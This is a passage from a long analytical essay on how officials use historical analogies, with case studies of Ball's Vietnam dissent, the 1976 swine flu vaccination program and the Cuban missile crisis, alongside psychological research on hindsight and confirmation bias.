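Historians and political scientists can also resist the idea that events could have gone differently, even though they know far more about the past than Fischhoff's students knew about Nepal. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to judge claims that a famous event had nearly turned out another way. The more strongly experts believed in general laws of international politics, and the more they disliked leaving questions open, the more likely they were to reject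 near misses that threatened those laws. For instance, someone who thinks nuclear weapons keep great powers at peace has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis almost ended in war.

An expert who rejects a near miss may be right, but the finding is damaging because the experts' existing beliefs predicted which near misses they rejected. The lesson of Munich is a law that survives because its defenders dismiss every close call, so its survival is weak evidence for it.

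Fischhoff reports that warning people about hindsight bias has little effect, and that making them argue that the event could have turned out otherwise works better. But Tetlock and Lebow found that imagining alternatives can go too far. When experts divided the ways the Cuban missile crisis might have ended in violence into more and more specific scenarios, they thought violence more likely, and their probabilities could add up to more than 100 percent. The experts most open to alternatives were the most prone to this error.

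### What happens when someone supplies the lesson

If lessons are this adjustable, a speaker can change what people expect from the present by changing what they believe about the past. Ghilani and colleagues ran four experiments on this. The two that paired Munich or Versailles with the nuclear negotiations with Iran compared different events, while the third kept the event the same and changed only its supposed consequences.

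In that study, 361 people, mostly Belgian and French, read about Italy's part in the military campaign against the Islamic State and then about American strikes on al-Qaeda targets in 1998. In one version, new evidence showed that the strikes had provoked the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the other, al-Qaeda had planned those attacks long before, and the strikes had prevented something worse. Ghilani and colleagues report that people who read that the strikes had backfired expected less success from the Italian campaign.

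This is the only one of the four studies to find an overall effect, and it has weaknesses. The article's table of averages shows the opposite pattern from its text, perhaps because two columns were swapped. The two groups also did not differ on whether terrorists would attack Italy, the question on which the lesson that strikes provoke revenge bears most directly.

The fourth study concerned Catalonia, whose government held a referendum on independence from Spain in 2017. The 397 participants read either that Kosovo's push for independence had been the main trigger of the violence there or that it had been only a minor cause. The two groups had the same expectations for Catalonia. Ghilani and colleagues suggest that both versions may have made independence look dangerous, so the study cannot show whether the analogy had any effect.

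The combined effect across the four studies is too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence is stronger for a larger effect among people who knew little about the present case. Among those who knew a lot, the effect was only 0.06 standard deviations. In the first study, knowing about the past event did not offer the same protection. If that holds for officials, an hour studying what Iran's government wants will do more to protect them from a bad analogy than an hour studying Munich.

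This finding may not hold for officials. The participants rated their own knowledge and had read only a few paragraphs about a past event. Officials have often held their lessons for decades and built careers on them. Ghilani and colleagues note that well-informed policymakers often rely on analogies, and they suggest that the effect might be strong among both the least and the most knowledgeable, though their data showed no sign of this.

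General Curtis LeMay's advice during the Cuban missile crisis shows the danger of trusting expertise too far. In October 1962 LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, knew as much as almost anyone in Washington about Soviet and American forces, and he told President Kennedy that not bombing the missile sites in Cuba would be "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich." He may have meant it partly as a jab, since Kennedy's father had supported Chamberlain while ambassador in London. Kennedy had the same intelligence, but he thought instead of the miscalculations that led to the First World War and chose a blockade.

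## Testing: why analogies are seldom checked

In the Cuban missile crisis, LeMay's comparison with Munich and Kennedy's with 1914 pointed to opposite policies, so at least one was a poor guide. An official could have tested them in several ways. One was to look for differences that affect the outcome. Both sides had nuclear weapons in 1962 and neither did in 1938, so an attack that might have been wise against Hitler could have been disastrous against Khrushchev. Another was to try a rival analogy, as Kennedy did. A third was to decide in advance what evidence would make him reject the comparison. If Khrushchev was another Hitler, he should have taken a mere blockade for weakness and sent his missile ships through it. The ships stopped or turned back, which counted against LeMay's comparison.

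The table applies these tests to three decisions with unusually full records. The third is the 1976 US decision to vaccinate the whole population against a flu virus that officials compared with the one that caused the 1918 pandemic.

| Decision | Did anyone list differences that mattered? | Did anyone compare other cases? | Did anyone name evidence that would change the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
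| Korea, June 1950 | Not in the minutes | Not in the minutes | Not in the minutes |
| Vietnam, 1964–65 | Yes, George Ball for Korea and McGeorge Bundy for France | Yes | Ball suggested a trial period |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Mostly in private | Yes, the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 | An adviser asked for it and got no answer |

In two of the three decisions, someone tested the analogy or asked for a test and the government went ahead anyway, which forgetfulness can't explain.

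### Ball's memoranda

Ball's work as a lawyer had often taken him to Paris, where he learned a lot about the French defeat in Vietnam. In November 1961, when two of Kennedy's advisers proposed sending combat troops, Ball told the president that the United States would have 300,000 men there within five years. Kennedy told him he was "crazier than Hell." At the end of 1966, the United States had about 385,000 troops in Vietnam.

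White (2007), in *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s*, shows that Ball then said little for almost three years. He resumed his dissent in earnest after a September 1964 meeting at which Johnson asked him to act as a critic of the other advisers' case. On October 5 he finished a 67-page memorandum on the assumptions behind American policy, which The Atlantic published in 1972. In one part, he argued that South Vietnam was not Korea and gave five differences.

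| | South Korea, 1950 | South Vietnam, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for American troops | A United Nations mandate | A request from Saigon and a regional treaty |
| Allies | Many countries sent troops | The United States was almost alone |
| Government | Stable | Chaotic |
| People | Newly independent and fresh for war | Tired after nearly twenty years of fighting |
| Enemy's method | A massive invasion across a border | Slow infiltration and a local insurgency |

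The first two differences affected how much support the United States could expect abroad. The other three were causal differences, because they affected whether American troops could save the South. On one of these, Ball overstated South Korea's stability. Its president, Syngman Rhee, had faced guerrilla revolts, and his supporters had done badly in an election weeks before the invasion. But Rhee's army and government kept fighting.

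Ball sent copies to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, but not to Johnson, who was in the last weeks of an election campaign. The four men discussed the paper on November 7, and the other three opposed it. Ball recalled that McNamara was "absolutely horrified" and treated the memorandum as "next to treason." William Bundy had meanwhile written his own 42-page paper, which, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments.

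Johnson first saw the memorandum in late February 1965, when Ball gave it to an aide, Bill Moyers. By then the president had decided on sustained bombing of the North. Moyers reported that Johnson found it fascinating and wanted to know why he hadn't read it before. Johnson called a meeting to discuss it, at which McNamara said Ball had greatly exaggerated the American difficulties, and the policy did not change.

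Ball wrote more papers that spring and summer. On June 18 he told Johnson he could accept more troops for a trial period, which would have given the president a set time to review the results. By the end of the month he was recommending withdrawal. At the White House meetings on July 21 he predicted a long war, falling public support and defeat. Johnson took him seriously enough to ask whether Western soldiers could fight in jungle and rice paddies without good intelligence, but he also asked whether withdrawal would make the United States look like a "paper tiger." Most of the arguments against Ball that day were about the consequences of leaving. If the others thought withdrawal was unacceptable, they did not need to show that Vietnam was like Korea.

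White mainly criticizes Ball himself. Ball raised no objection when Johnson retaliated for the reported attacks in the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, and he helped draft the congressional resolution that let the president use force. He was also silent when Johnson ordered the bombing. White thinks that Ball kept quiet to preserve his influence, and that it was too late by the time he spoke up consistently.

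### Confirmation bias

Psychologists usually explain neglected tests by confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or credit mainly the evidence that fits what one already believes. In the standard experiment, from 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule. He asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three, and told them each time whether their set obeyed it. Most students guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24. Wason kept saying yes, and they grew confident. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students reached it without first announcing a wrong rule, because most had not proposed sets that broke their own guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

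An official who asks how Vietnam is like Korea will also find many similarities. Robinson (2011), in *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars*, lists about ten that Americans see between the two wars, including a Communist north fighting a non-Communist south, guerrillas alongside regular troops, and arguments over bombing. Each fits the idea that Vietnam was another Korea, but also the idea that it was a revolution American troops could not defeat. Asking what was true of Korea but false of Vietnam, as Ball did, could tell the two ideas apart.

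A second experiment examined how people treat evidence once they have it. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against, two invented studies. One study found that executions deter murder and the other found that they don't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better done and found faults in the other, and both sides reported being more convinced than before.

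McGeorge Bundy's rebuttal of the French analogy looks like this kind of uneven scrutiny. In the text that Digital History reproduces, he counted troops on both sides, noted that the French parliament never allowed conscripts to serve in Indochina, and cited a Harris poll in which 62 percent of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis. But he was comparing France after seven years of war with the United States at the start of its ground war. Ball worried about where the Americans would be after several more years, and a poll from June 1965 could not show that. Bundy's paper also reported that 32 percent of the public already thought the country might be in a land war it couldn't win. He does not seem to have examined the Korean precedent, which favored sending troops, in nearly as much detail.

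Bias isn't the only explanation, though. A good lawyer's brief for one side would look much the same.

### Belief perseverance

People also keep beliefs after the evidence for them has been discredited, which is called belief perseverance. In 1975 Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. They told some students they had done very well and others they had done badly, then explained that the scores were fake and unrelated to their answers. Students who had been told they did well still rated their ability at the task higher than those told they did badly.

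A later experiment by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross is closer to reasoning from history. Students read about two firefighters whose records suggested that people who like risk make either better or worse firefighters. When the researchers revealed that they had made the firefighters up, the students went on believing whichever theory they had read, and more strongly if they had written an explanation of why it should be true. An explanation still seems sensible after the case that prompted it is discredited, so an official who has worked out why firmness stops aggressors could keep that lesson after learning that he had the history of 1938 wrong.

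The closest match in the Vietnam record is McNamara's judgment of Ball. In February 1965 he told the president that Ball exaggerated the problems. In July he reported to Johnson that the situation had worsened in each of the past two years. He had largely lost his ground for dismissing Ball, but he still rejected Ball's advice and asked for more troops. This isn't conclusive either. The students had no evidence left for their beliefs, while McNamara still thought that losing South Vietnam would damage American credibility, so he could sensibly keep the policy after losing one of his reasons for it.

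### Swine flu and 1918

In January 1976 respiratory illness spread among new recruits at Fort Dix, a crowded Army training base in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On February 12 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught a flu virus normally confined to pigs. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, report a final count of 13 cases, including the death, and estimate that about 230 recruits were infected. The virus disappeared from the base in February, and no laboratory ever isolated it from anyone elsewhere. Doctors in the surrounding towns found only that winter's ordinary flu strain.

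Experts thought a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, many of them healthy young adults. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study that the next secretary of health commissioned, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) explain why the comparison was persuasive. Nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies. The last two big changes in the virus, in 1957 and 1968, had both led to pandemics, and many specialists expected one about every ten or eleven years. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, warned in the New York Times on February 13 that the next pandemic was coming soon.

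The virus's resemblance to the 1918 strain was good evidence that young people were vulnerable, because the proteins on a virus's surface determine who is already immune. But it was poor evidence that the virus would be as deadly. No laboratory could test how deadly it would be, the same type of virus had been mild in the 1920s, and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many victims in 1918.

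David Sencer, the CDC's director, consulted his outside advisers on March 10. One of them, Reuel Stallones, summed up their reasoning: the virus was new and passed between people, a pandemic had always followed a new strain before, and this time there was time to vaccinate. "If we believe in preventive medicine," he concluded, "we have no choice." But "always" was based on very few cases, and it left out any new strains that had infected a few people and died out unnoticed. No one knew how many of those there had been.

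The advisers did not tell each other how likely they thought a pandemic was. In the chapter *Sencer Decides*, Neustadt and Fineberg report that Kilbourne thought it very likely, while most of the others privately put the odds between 2 and 20 percent, figures they gave the two researchers afterward. Many doctors thought it unprofessional to put a number on a judgment they couldn't call scientific, especially in front of laymen.

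In his memorandum to his superiors, Sencer therefore wrote of a "strong possibility" and gave the death toll of 1918 as his second fact. He called the choice "go or no go." President Gerald Ford heard that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. On March 24 he gathered a group of scientists and asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. A specialist who thought a pandemic very likely and one who thought it a 2 percent risk could both vote yes, so Ford could not learn the odds from the vote. He went straight to the press room and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States."

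### Alexander's question

At the March 10 meeting Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked at what stage of preparations, and on what evidence about the course of the disease, the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A New York Times reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered. Alexander was mild-mannered, and other members remembered only vaguely that he had said something about stockpiling. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not ask him to elaborate.

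Sencer's staff had considered stockpiling the day before and rejected it. A shot takes two weeks to give immunity and flu takes a few days to make someone ill, so they feared that air travelers would spread the virus across the country before clinics could catch up. This is a serious argument, but the committee never discussed it. In April Alexander wrote to Sencer that he disagreed that mass vaccination had to follow "unless there was another swine outbreak."

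In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg generalize his question: what evidence, about which things and by when, would make us change course, and to what? As an answer for 1976, they suggest that the government could have made the vaccine at once and announced that shots would begin after a second outbreak of a given size.

Because there was no agreed answer, nothing that happened that summer counted as a reason to stop. By late June the virus had not appeared even in the Southern Hemisphere, where it was flu season. Trials showed that a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms and fevers. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and had supported Ford in March, now argued for stockpiling the vaccine and training volunteers to give it quickly. Sencer opposed this, citing a staff study that *Field Trials* criticizes for assuming, among other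 things, that emergency clinics would close on Sundays. The manufacturers' insurers would not cover the program, so in August Congress made the government liable for injuries.

Vaccination began on October 1. Ten days later three elderly people with heart conditions died shortly after getting shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nine states suspended the program for a few days, although investigators found no link between the deaths and the vaccine. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received shots, about twice as many as in any earlier flu season. There was almost no swine flu for the vaccine to prevent. *Starting and Stopping* mentions one case in Missouri that could not be traced directly to pigs.

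In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare paralysis that usually passes but can kill. More reports followed from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey, and a quick survey in eleven states suggested that vaccinated people had a higher risk. On December 16 the government suspended the program, and mass vaccination against swine flu never resumed. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 cases among 45 million people. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

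### Haste, deference and the cost of reopening a decision

Haste can explain some untested analogies, but not all. It fits June 1950, when Seoul fell three days after the invasion began, but not Vietnam, where Johnson's advisers had Ball's list for more than nine months before the July decision. In 1976, only one part of the flu program was urgent. Drug companies grow flu vaccine in fertilized eggs, and they were about to slaughter the roosters, so someone had to order production within about two weeks. The government did not have to decide on injections in March. Sencer put both decisions into one proposal with one deadline. The White House did not separate them, and one budget official saw no reason to make the president decide twice.

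Deference mattered in both later cases. Johnson prized loyalty, and White thinks he wanted one critic but disliked it when Ball recruited others. Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked in the State Department and the White House, argues in *How Could Vietnam Happen* (1968) that making Ball the official dissenter tamed him. The role let Ball feel he had fought for what was right and the others feel they had given the opposing view a full hearing. In 1976 Sencer picked the members of the committee that advised him. Martin Goldfield, the New Jersey epidemiologist whose laboratory had first noticed the odd virus, criticized the plan on television. A senior colleague who agreed with much of what he said then told him to "close ranks."

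Reversing a decision is also politically difficult. Ford's aides believed that if he turned down Sencer's memorandum, someone would leak it, and one called it "a gun to our head." Once Ford had announced the program on television, changing the plan would have meant admitting that the danger had shrunk, with an election in November. These pressures could keep people quiet even if they weren't biased, and several people who privately doubted the comparison with 1918 said nothing.

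These pressures also make it hard to tell how much confirmation bias contributed. The bias is real, since people in the experiments stuck to a guess even when they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. But in Washington changing one's mind could end a career, and either the bias or that risk would lead officials to leave an analogy unquestioned.

### When a rough precedent is the best guide

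Defenders of the flu program argue that officials had no time for anything better. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) write that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. They also say that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and compared the threat with 1957 and 1968, but this is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memorandum, which cited the 1918 death toll. Kilbourne also stood by his call for immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

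The strongest part of this defense concerns vaccine production. In 1957 and 1968 the vaccine had come too late for most Americans, and that lesson did apply in 1976. The World Health Organization recommended waiting to see what the virus did. *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the “Lessons” of 1976* (2010) argues that this policy relied on such patchy surveillance that it would have repeated the earlier failures. Low odds of a severe pandemic don't refute the defense either. If there had been only a 2 percent chance of another 1918, with 450,000 deaths, the expected toll would still have been 9,000, easily enough to justify buying the eggs needed to grow vaccine.

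The same calculation gives much weaker support for injecting everyone before a second outbreak. Most of the benefit of early shots depended on the virus spreading faster than clinics could vaccinate people, and nobody had properly examined whether it would. Some state officials who doubted the threat told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if swine flu had returned, though they never had to try.

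Truman could make a similar defense for June 1950. South Korea was collapsing, the analogy to the 1930s gave him a quick reason to act, and he might have lost the chance if he had spent a week on historical research. But he made his commitments in stages, and at each one his advisers could have asked what they would expect to see if Stalin were not another Hitler. The flu committee, which met for several hours on March 10, could have ordered the eggs that afternoon and spent the rest of the meeting on Alexander's question.

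## How strong the evidence against policymakers is

Historians know a lot about how officials used analogies in decisions about Korea, Vietnam and swine flu, partly because people wanted to find out what had gone wrong. Governments rarely commission studies of threats they handled well and then forgot, but May's claim about what officials "ordinarily" do also covers how they handled those threats.

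### Choosing cases because they failed

Suppose officials rely on a historical analogy in 100 decisions, and 20 turn out badly. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Turned out badly | Turned out well | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked the analogy | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| Someone checked the analogy | 4 | 16 | 20% |

A scholar who studies only the 20 bad outcomes will find that nobody checked the analogy in 16 of them, and may conclude that unchecked analogies cause fiascos. In this example they don't, because decisions fail equally often whether or not anyone checks. The scholar could discover this only by also studying the 80 decisions that turned out well. May would still be right that officials usually reason carelessly, since they left the analogy unchecked in 80 of the 100 decisions, but their carelessness would have done no harm.

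Policymakers may also misuse history more often than the famous cases suggest, because some mistakes leave little trace. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) retells a story about Paul Bremer, who ran the American occupation of Iraq. In July 2003, when an adviser suggested borrowing counterinsurgency methods from Vietnam, Bremer reportedly exploded: "This is not Vietnam. This is Iraq!" A journalist happened to record the outburst, but most officials who dismiss a useful precedent probably do it more quietly.

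### Judges who know the ending

Scholars who assess these decisions know how they turned out, so they are open to the same hindsight bias they find in officials. When George Ball wrote his 1964 memorandum on Vietnam, it was one long paper among many, and his colleagues thought he was exaggerating. It is easy to admire now that we know how the war ended.

Even a short delay makes it hard to recover what people could have known. Roberta Wohlstetter had written a well-known study of why the United States failed to foresee the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), only three years after the Cuban missile crisis, she found the atmosphere of autumn 1962 almost as hard to recall as the weeks before the Pearl Harbor attack.

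One way to check whether the critics are relying on hindsight is to ask whether the reasoning behind a decision that ended well would pass their tests. The usual example is President Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

### Kennedy and 1914

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He met for nearly a week with a group of advisers, the ExComm, then announced a naval blockade. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. According to the United States Institute of Peace, American universities have traditionally taught the crisis as "a shining example of crisis management." Ernest May and Richard Neustadt made it the opening "success story" of their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*.

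In 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the first month of the First World War. He concluded from it that governments can stumble into a war none of them wants. Robert Kennedy, his brother and attorney general, recalls in *Thirteen Days*, a memoir of the crisis, that the president said he would not let anyone write "a comparable book about this time, *The Missiles of October*."

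If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in war, critics might well have cited Kennedy's comparison with 1914 as a misuse of history. He relied on *The Guns of August*, a vivid book he had read a few months before, as one would expect if he chose the analogy because it came easily to mind. The lesson he drew, that countries can stumble into a war nobody wants, was also disputed. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer had argued that Germany's leaders knowingly risked a general war in 1914 to gain power in Europe. If Fischer was right, 1914 is a poor example of a war nobody wanted.

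Kennedy's defenders can reply that he needed to learn only that leaders under pressure misjudge each other and lose control of events. That could be true even if Germany was mainly to blame for 1914. It was also a reason to move slowly and leave Khrushchev a way out, which Kennedy did. But the evidence that Tuchman's book influenced him comes largely from his brother's memoir, and the White House tapes have shown that the memoir is unreliable on another analogy.

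### "Pearl Harbor in reverse"

During the crisis, several advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. *Pearl Harbor In Reverse* (Tierney 2007) traces the comparison through President Kennedy's secret tapes of the meetings. Memoirs by Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, the president's special counsel, suggest that Robert Kennedy introduced it, but the tapes show that John McCone, the director of the CIA, and Ball raised it first. On October 18 Ball said that striking without warning was "not conduct that one expects of the United States."

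Robert Kennedy began the Cuban missile crisis as a hawk. On the first day he wondered aloud whether the United States could find a pretext for war and "sink the Maine again," referring to the American battleship whose explosion in Havana harbor helped start the Spanish–American War. The president also expected at first to bomb the missile sites. Both men changed their minds within days. Tierney argues that the Pearl Harbor comparison was enough by itself to make the president reject a strike without warning. Surprise made a strike militarily attractive, so rejecting it pushed him toward the blockade.

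There is a strong argument that the Pearl Harbor analogy mattered in the Cuban missile crisis, because it worked against what the Kennedys had wanted to do. Their habits don't explain the change either. In March 1961 the president told Congress that American arms would never strike the first blow, and three weeks later he backed the invasion at the Bay of Pigs. On the second day of the missile crisis he approved sabotage in Cuba that included a grenade attack on the Chinese embassy in Havana. Since he had shown so few scruples about Cuba, he had little reason to mention Pearl Harbor unless it troubled him.

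Kennedy had reasons to prefer a blockade besides the Pearl Harbor analogy. Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later* attributes the rejection of an air strike partly to practical difficulty and partly to moral objections. Air Force commanders could not promise to destroy every missile, and Kennedy feared that Khrushchev would retaliate against West Berlin. He might have chosen the blockade even if nobody had mentioned Pearl Harbor.

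Even if the analogy did influence him, it may not have been a good one. Tierney concludes that the planned strike was not morally analogous to Pearl Harbor. After the Bay of Pigs, both Fidel Castro and Khrushchev thought an American attack quite likely, so the strike might not have surprised them. An American-backed force had already invaded Cuba once, whereas Japan attacked the United States in 1941 while the two countries were still negotiating.

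Luck also contributed to the good outcome. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Cuban Missile Crisis After Sixty Years* (2022) notes that nuclear war was closer than people realized at the time. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of the literature, reports that recent histories tend to treat the crisis as a near-catastrophe avoided by luck, and no longer as an American victory. On October 27, for example, American ships dropped signaling charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. But Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about, so an invasion would have been even more dangerous than the hawks thought. The blockade was riskier than Kennedy knew, but it was still probably better than the alternatives.

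The ExComm had an advantage over Truman's advisers in 1950 because its members argued about rival analogies for several days, with Munich on one side and Pearl Harbor on the other. That debate is a better reason to praise its use of history than Khrushchev's retreat is.

### Does a good analogy have to predict?

Critics and defenders of Kennedy's analogies tend to assume that a good analogy makes accurate predictions. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who had worked in Kennedy's White House, thought that history's role in policy must depend on how well it predicts events. Mumford, a political scientist, disagrees. He calls prediction "too strong a yardstick," because similar events may develop in the same way but are not guaranteed to. He thinks history can provide perspective and context at most, and that officials should ask for no more.

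Mumford's standard fits the missile crisis quite well. The Pearl Harbor comparison was a moral judgment, not a prediction of what Khrushchev would do. Kennedy learned from Tuchman's book about a danger to watch for, which is a kind of perspective.

But an official choosing between an air strike and a blockade has to predict what each will lead to. Mumford's standard also makes the charge of misuse harder to test, because it is much harder to judge whether an analogy gave someone useful perspective than to compare a forecast with what happened.

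Mumford also argues that since the September 11 attacks, politicians have increasingly chosen analogies to serve an ideology, as both sides did in the debate over the Iraq War. Commentators later compared the Arab uprisings of 2011 to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989, although most of the uprisings produced little lasting democracy.

The examples are real, but he does not count how often politicians did the same thing earlier. He acknowledges that the practice is old and quotes a letter in which Anthony Eden tried to win over President Dwight Eisenhower by comparing Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal to Hitler's early moves. He also describes President George W. Bush using an analogy as a private guide. The day after the September 11 attacks, Bush was frustrated that his advisers were thinking about the Gulf War. He had Vietnam in mind and wanted to prepare the public for a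 long struggle. In 2007 Bush used Vietnam again in a speech against leaving Iraq, so the same leader can use an analogy both to think and to persuade.

### Do some leaders reason better?

May criticizes policymakers as one group, but they could differ a good deal. *Individual Characteristics of Political Leaders and the Use of Analogy* (Dyson and Preston, 2006) compared leaders on policy expertise and on conceptual complexity, which is roughly how many sides of a question a person distinguishes. People high in complexity tend to see a mixture of interests in each country, rather than dividing countries into friends and enemies as people low in complexity do.

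Leaders' complexity had the most effect on their use of analogies. The great majority of low-complexity leaders' analogies were unsophisticated, and all came from the leader's own generation and culture. High-complexity leaders consistently used more sophisticated analogies and drew them from a wider range of sources. Expertise had less effect on where leaders found their analogies. Experts drew on personal experience only slightly more than others did, and both groups relied mostly on widely known events.

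The last result is a problem for the idea that first-hand experience usually determines which cases officials recall. It fits Munich's popularity among leaders of very different ages. The study does not show that complex leaders made better decisions, since a sophisticated comparison can still be wrong. Researchers also usually judge leaders' complexity from their words, so leaders who speak in careful qualifications may score well on both complexity and sophistication for the same reason.

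Experts may even rely on analogies more than other people do. Blair and colleagues cite a 1994 finding that reasoning from past cases was particularly common among foreign policy experts appointed to senior posts in the American national security bureaucracy.

### Students and officials

Most of the laboratory evidence on analogies, including Gilovich's experiment on irrelevant cues, comes from students and online volunteers. Officials may respond differently to the same information, so the findings may not apply to them.

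The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and on ordinary people. He compared how much each experimental change affected the two groups and, after correcting for the number of tests, found a significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons.

He also compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 leaders and 20,479 members of the American public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' opinions ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. He concludes, in the part of his abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), that many gaps in attitudes come from "basic compositional differences" and not from expertise. The economics blog infers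 that elites argue from the biases of their class. That goes further than the data, since people can share an opinion and still differ in how well they could defend it.

In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) found a weakness in the first result. They removed 23 comparisons that were not real tests of a political decision and merged similar ones from the same study. They then looked separately at the experiments that had clearly changed people's answers.

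| Comparisons | Number | Share in which elites and public responded differently |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 162 | 12% |
| After removing and merging | 90 | 23% |
| Only those that moved the public | 28 | 43% |
| Only those that moved elites | 30 | 63% |

Most of the experiments had no clear effect on either group, so the similar results are only weak evidence that the two groups would react alike to something that mattered to them. The last two rows, however, probably exaggerate the differences. When an effect in a small group reaches statistical significance, chance has often inflated it, and chance is unlikely to have inflated the other group's result in the same way.

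This evidence gives moderate reason to expect that officials share many of the public's biases, and weak reason to expect those biases to be equally strong. It concerns political judgments in general, so it may not hold for historical analogies. An official who has studied Korea for twenty years could respond to a comparison with Korea quite differently from a student, even if both react the same way to a change of wording.

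### Do groups correct individual mistakes?

Presidents seldom decide alone, and an adviser might catch an error that a president misses. Kertzer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, using three biases that can make conflict more likely.

| Bias | What the researchers varied | What a biased person does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks to avoid losses | Whether the same options described lives saved or lives lost | Gambles more when the options describe deaths |
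| Seeing harm as intended | How many people died in a military incident | Thinks the other side acted more deliberately when more people died |
| Distrusting an adversary's offers | Who had made a proposal | Likes the same proposal less when it comes from the adversary |

The first bias is easiest to see in a classic example with 600 lives at stake. Most people prefer a plan that will certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the same plans are described in terms of deaths, so that the choice is between 400 people certainly dying and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will die, most people choose the gamble.

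Participants in the three experiments worked alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where a leader heard advice and then decided. The groups, which discussed each problem in online chatrooms, were as biased as individuals, and neither structure reduced the bias significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as others and slightly more likely to disagree.

None of the three tasks tested historical analogies. A group might do better with analogies, because one member may know a fact that ruins the comparison, as Ball did about Vietnam. No such fact would help a group decide whether 400 deaths sound worse than 200 rescues. But members have to share what they know, and the flu advisers of 1976 didn't share their private estimates of the odds. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups mostly discuss information their members already have in common.

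*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which groups judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and changed their judgment less when they received new information. If the same is true of analogies, a cabinet that agrees on an analogy could be harder to talk out of it than a president deciding alone.

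Experience does not clearly solve this problem. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), a study of how the balance of experience between leaders and advisers affects decisions, notes that experience can have both good and bad psychological effects.

### A study that would settle it

Much of the disagreement persists because nobody has sampled decisions without regard to how they turned out. A better study would choose decisions at random from a complete list, so that forgotten crises had the same chance of inclusion as Vietnam. Researchers would read only documents written before each decision and record every analogy, who used it, what it predicted, and whether anyone tested it. Other researchers, who had not seen those records, would judge what happened over a fixed period, such as the next two years. The main comparison would be between how often tested and untested analogies predicted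 correctly, alongside decisions in which nobody used an analogy.

A study comparing decisions based on tested and untested analogies would have to be large. If untested analogies led to failure 40 percent of the time and tested ones 30 percent, researchers would need about 350 decisions of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The United States has had fewer than 700 international crises since 1918, so the sample would have to include many governments or many smaller decisions.

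Even then, a difference would not prove that testing helps. Governments probably test analogies more often when they have time, and decisions made with plenty of time may turn out better anyway. Researchers would have to compare decisions made under similar time pressure. Historians reading papers from October 1962 would also know how the crisis ended, even if they were instructed to ignore it.

Several existing datasets supply parts of such a study.

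- *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* provides a list of crises that does not depend on how they ended. It counts a state as being in a crisis when its top leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting. Keller, Yang and James, in *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, point out that a shortage of data has kept scholars from testing theories of decision-making rigorously, and they add information about how presidents decided to an existing set of crises.
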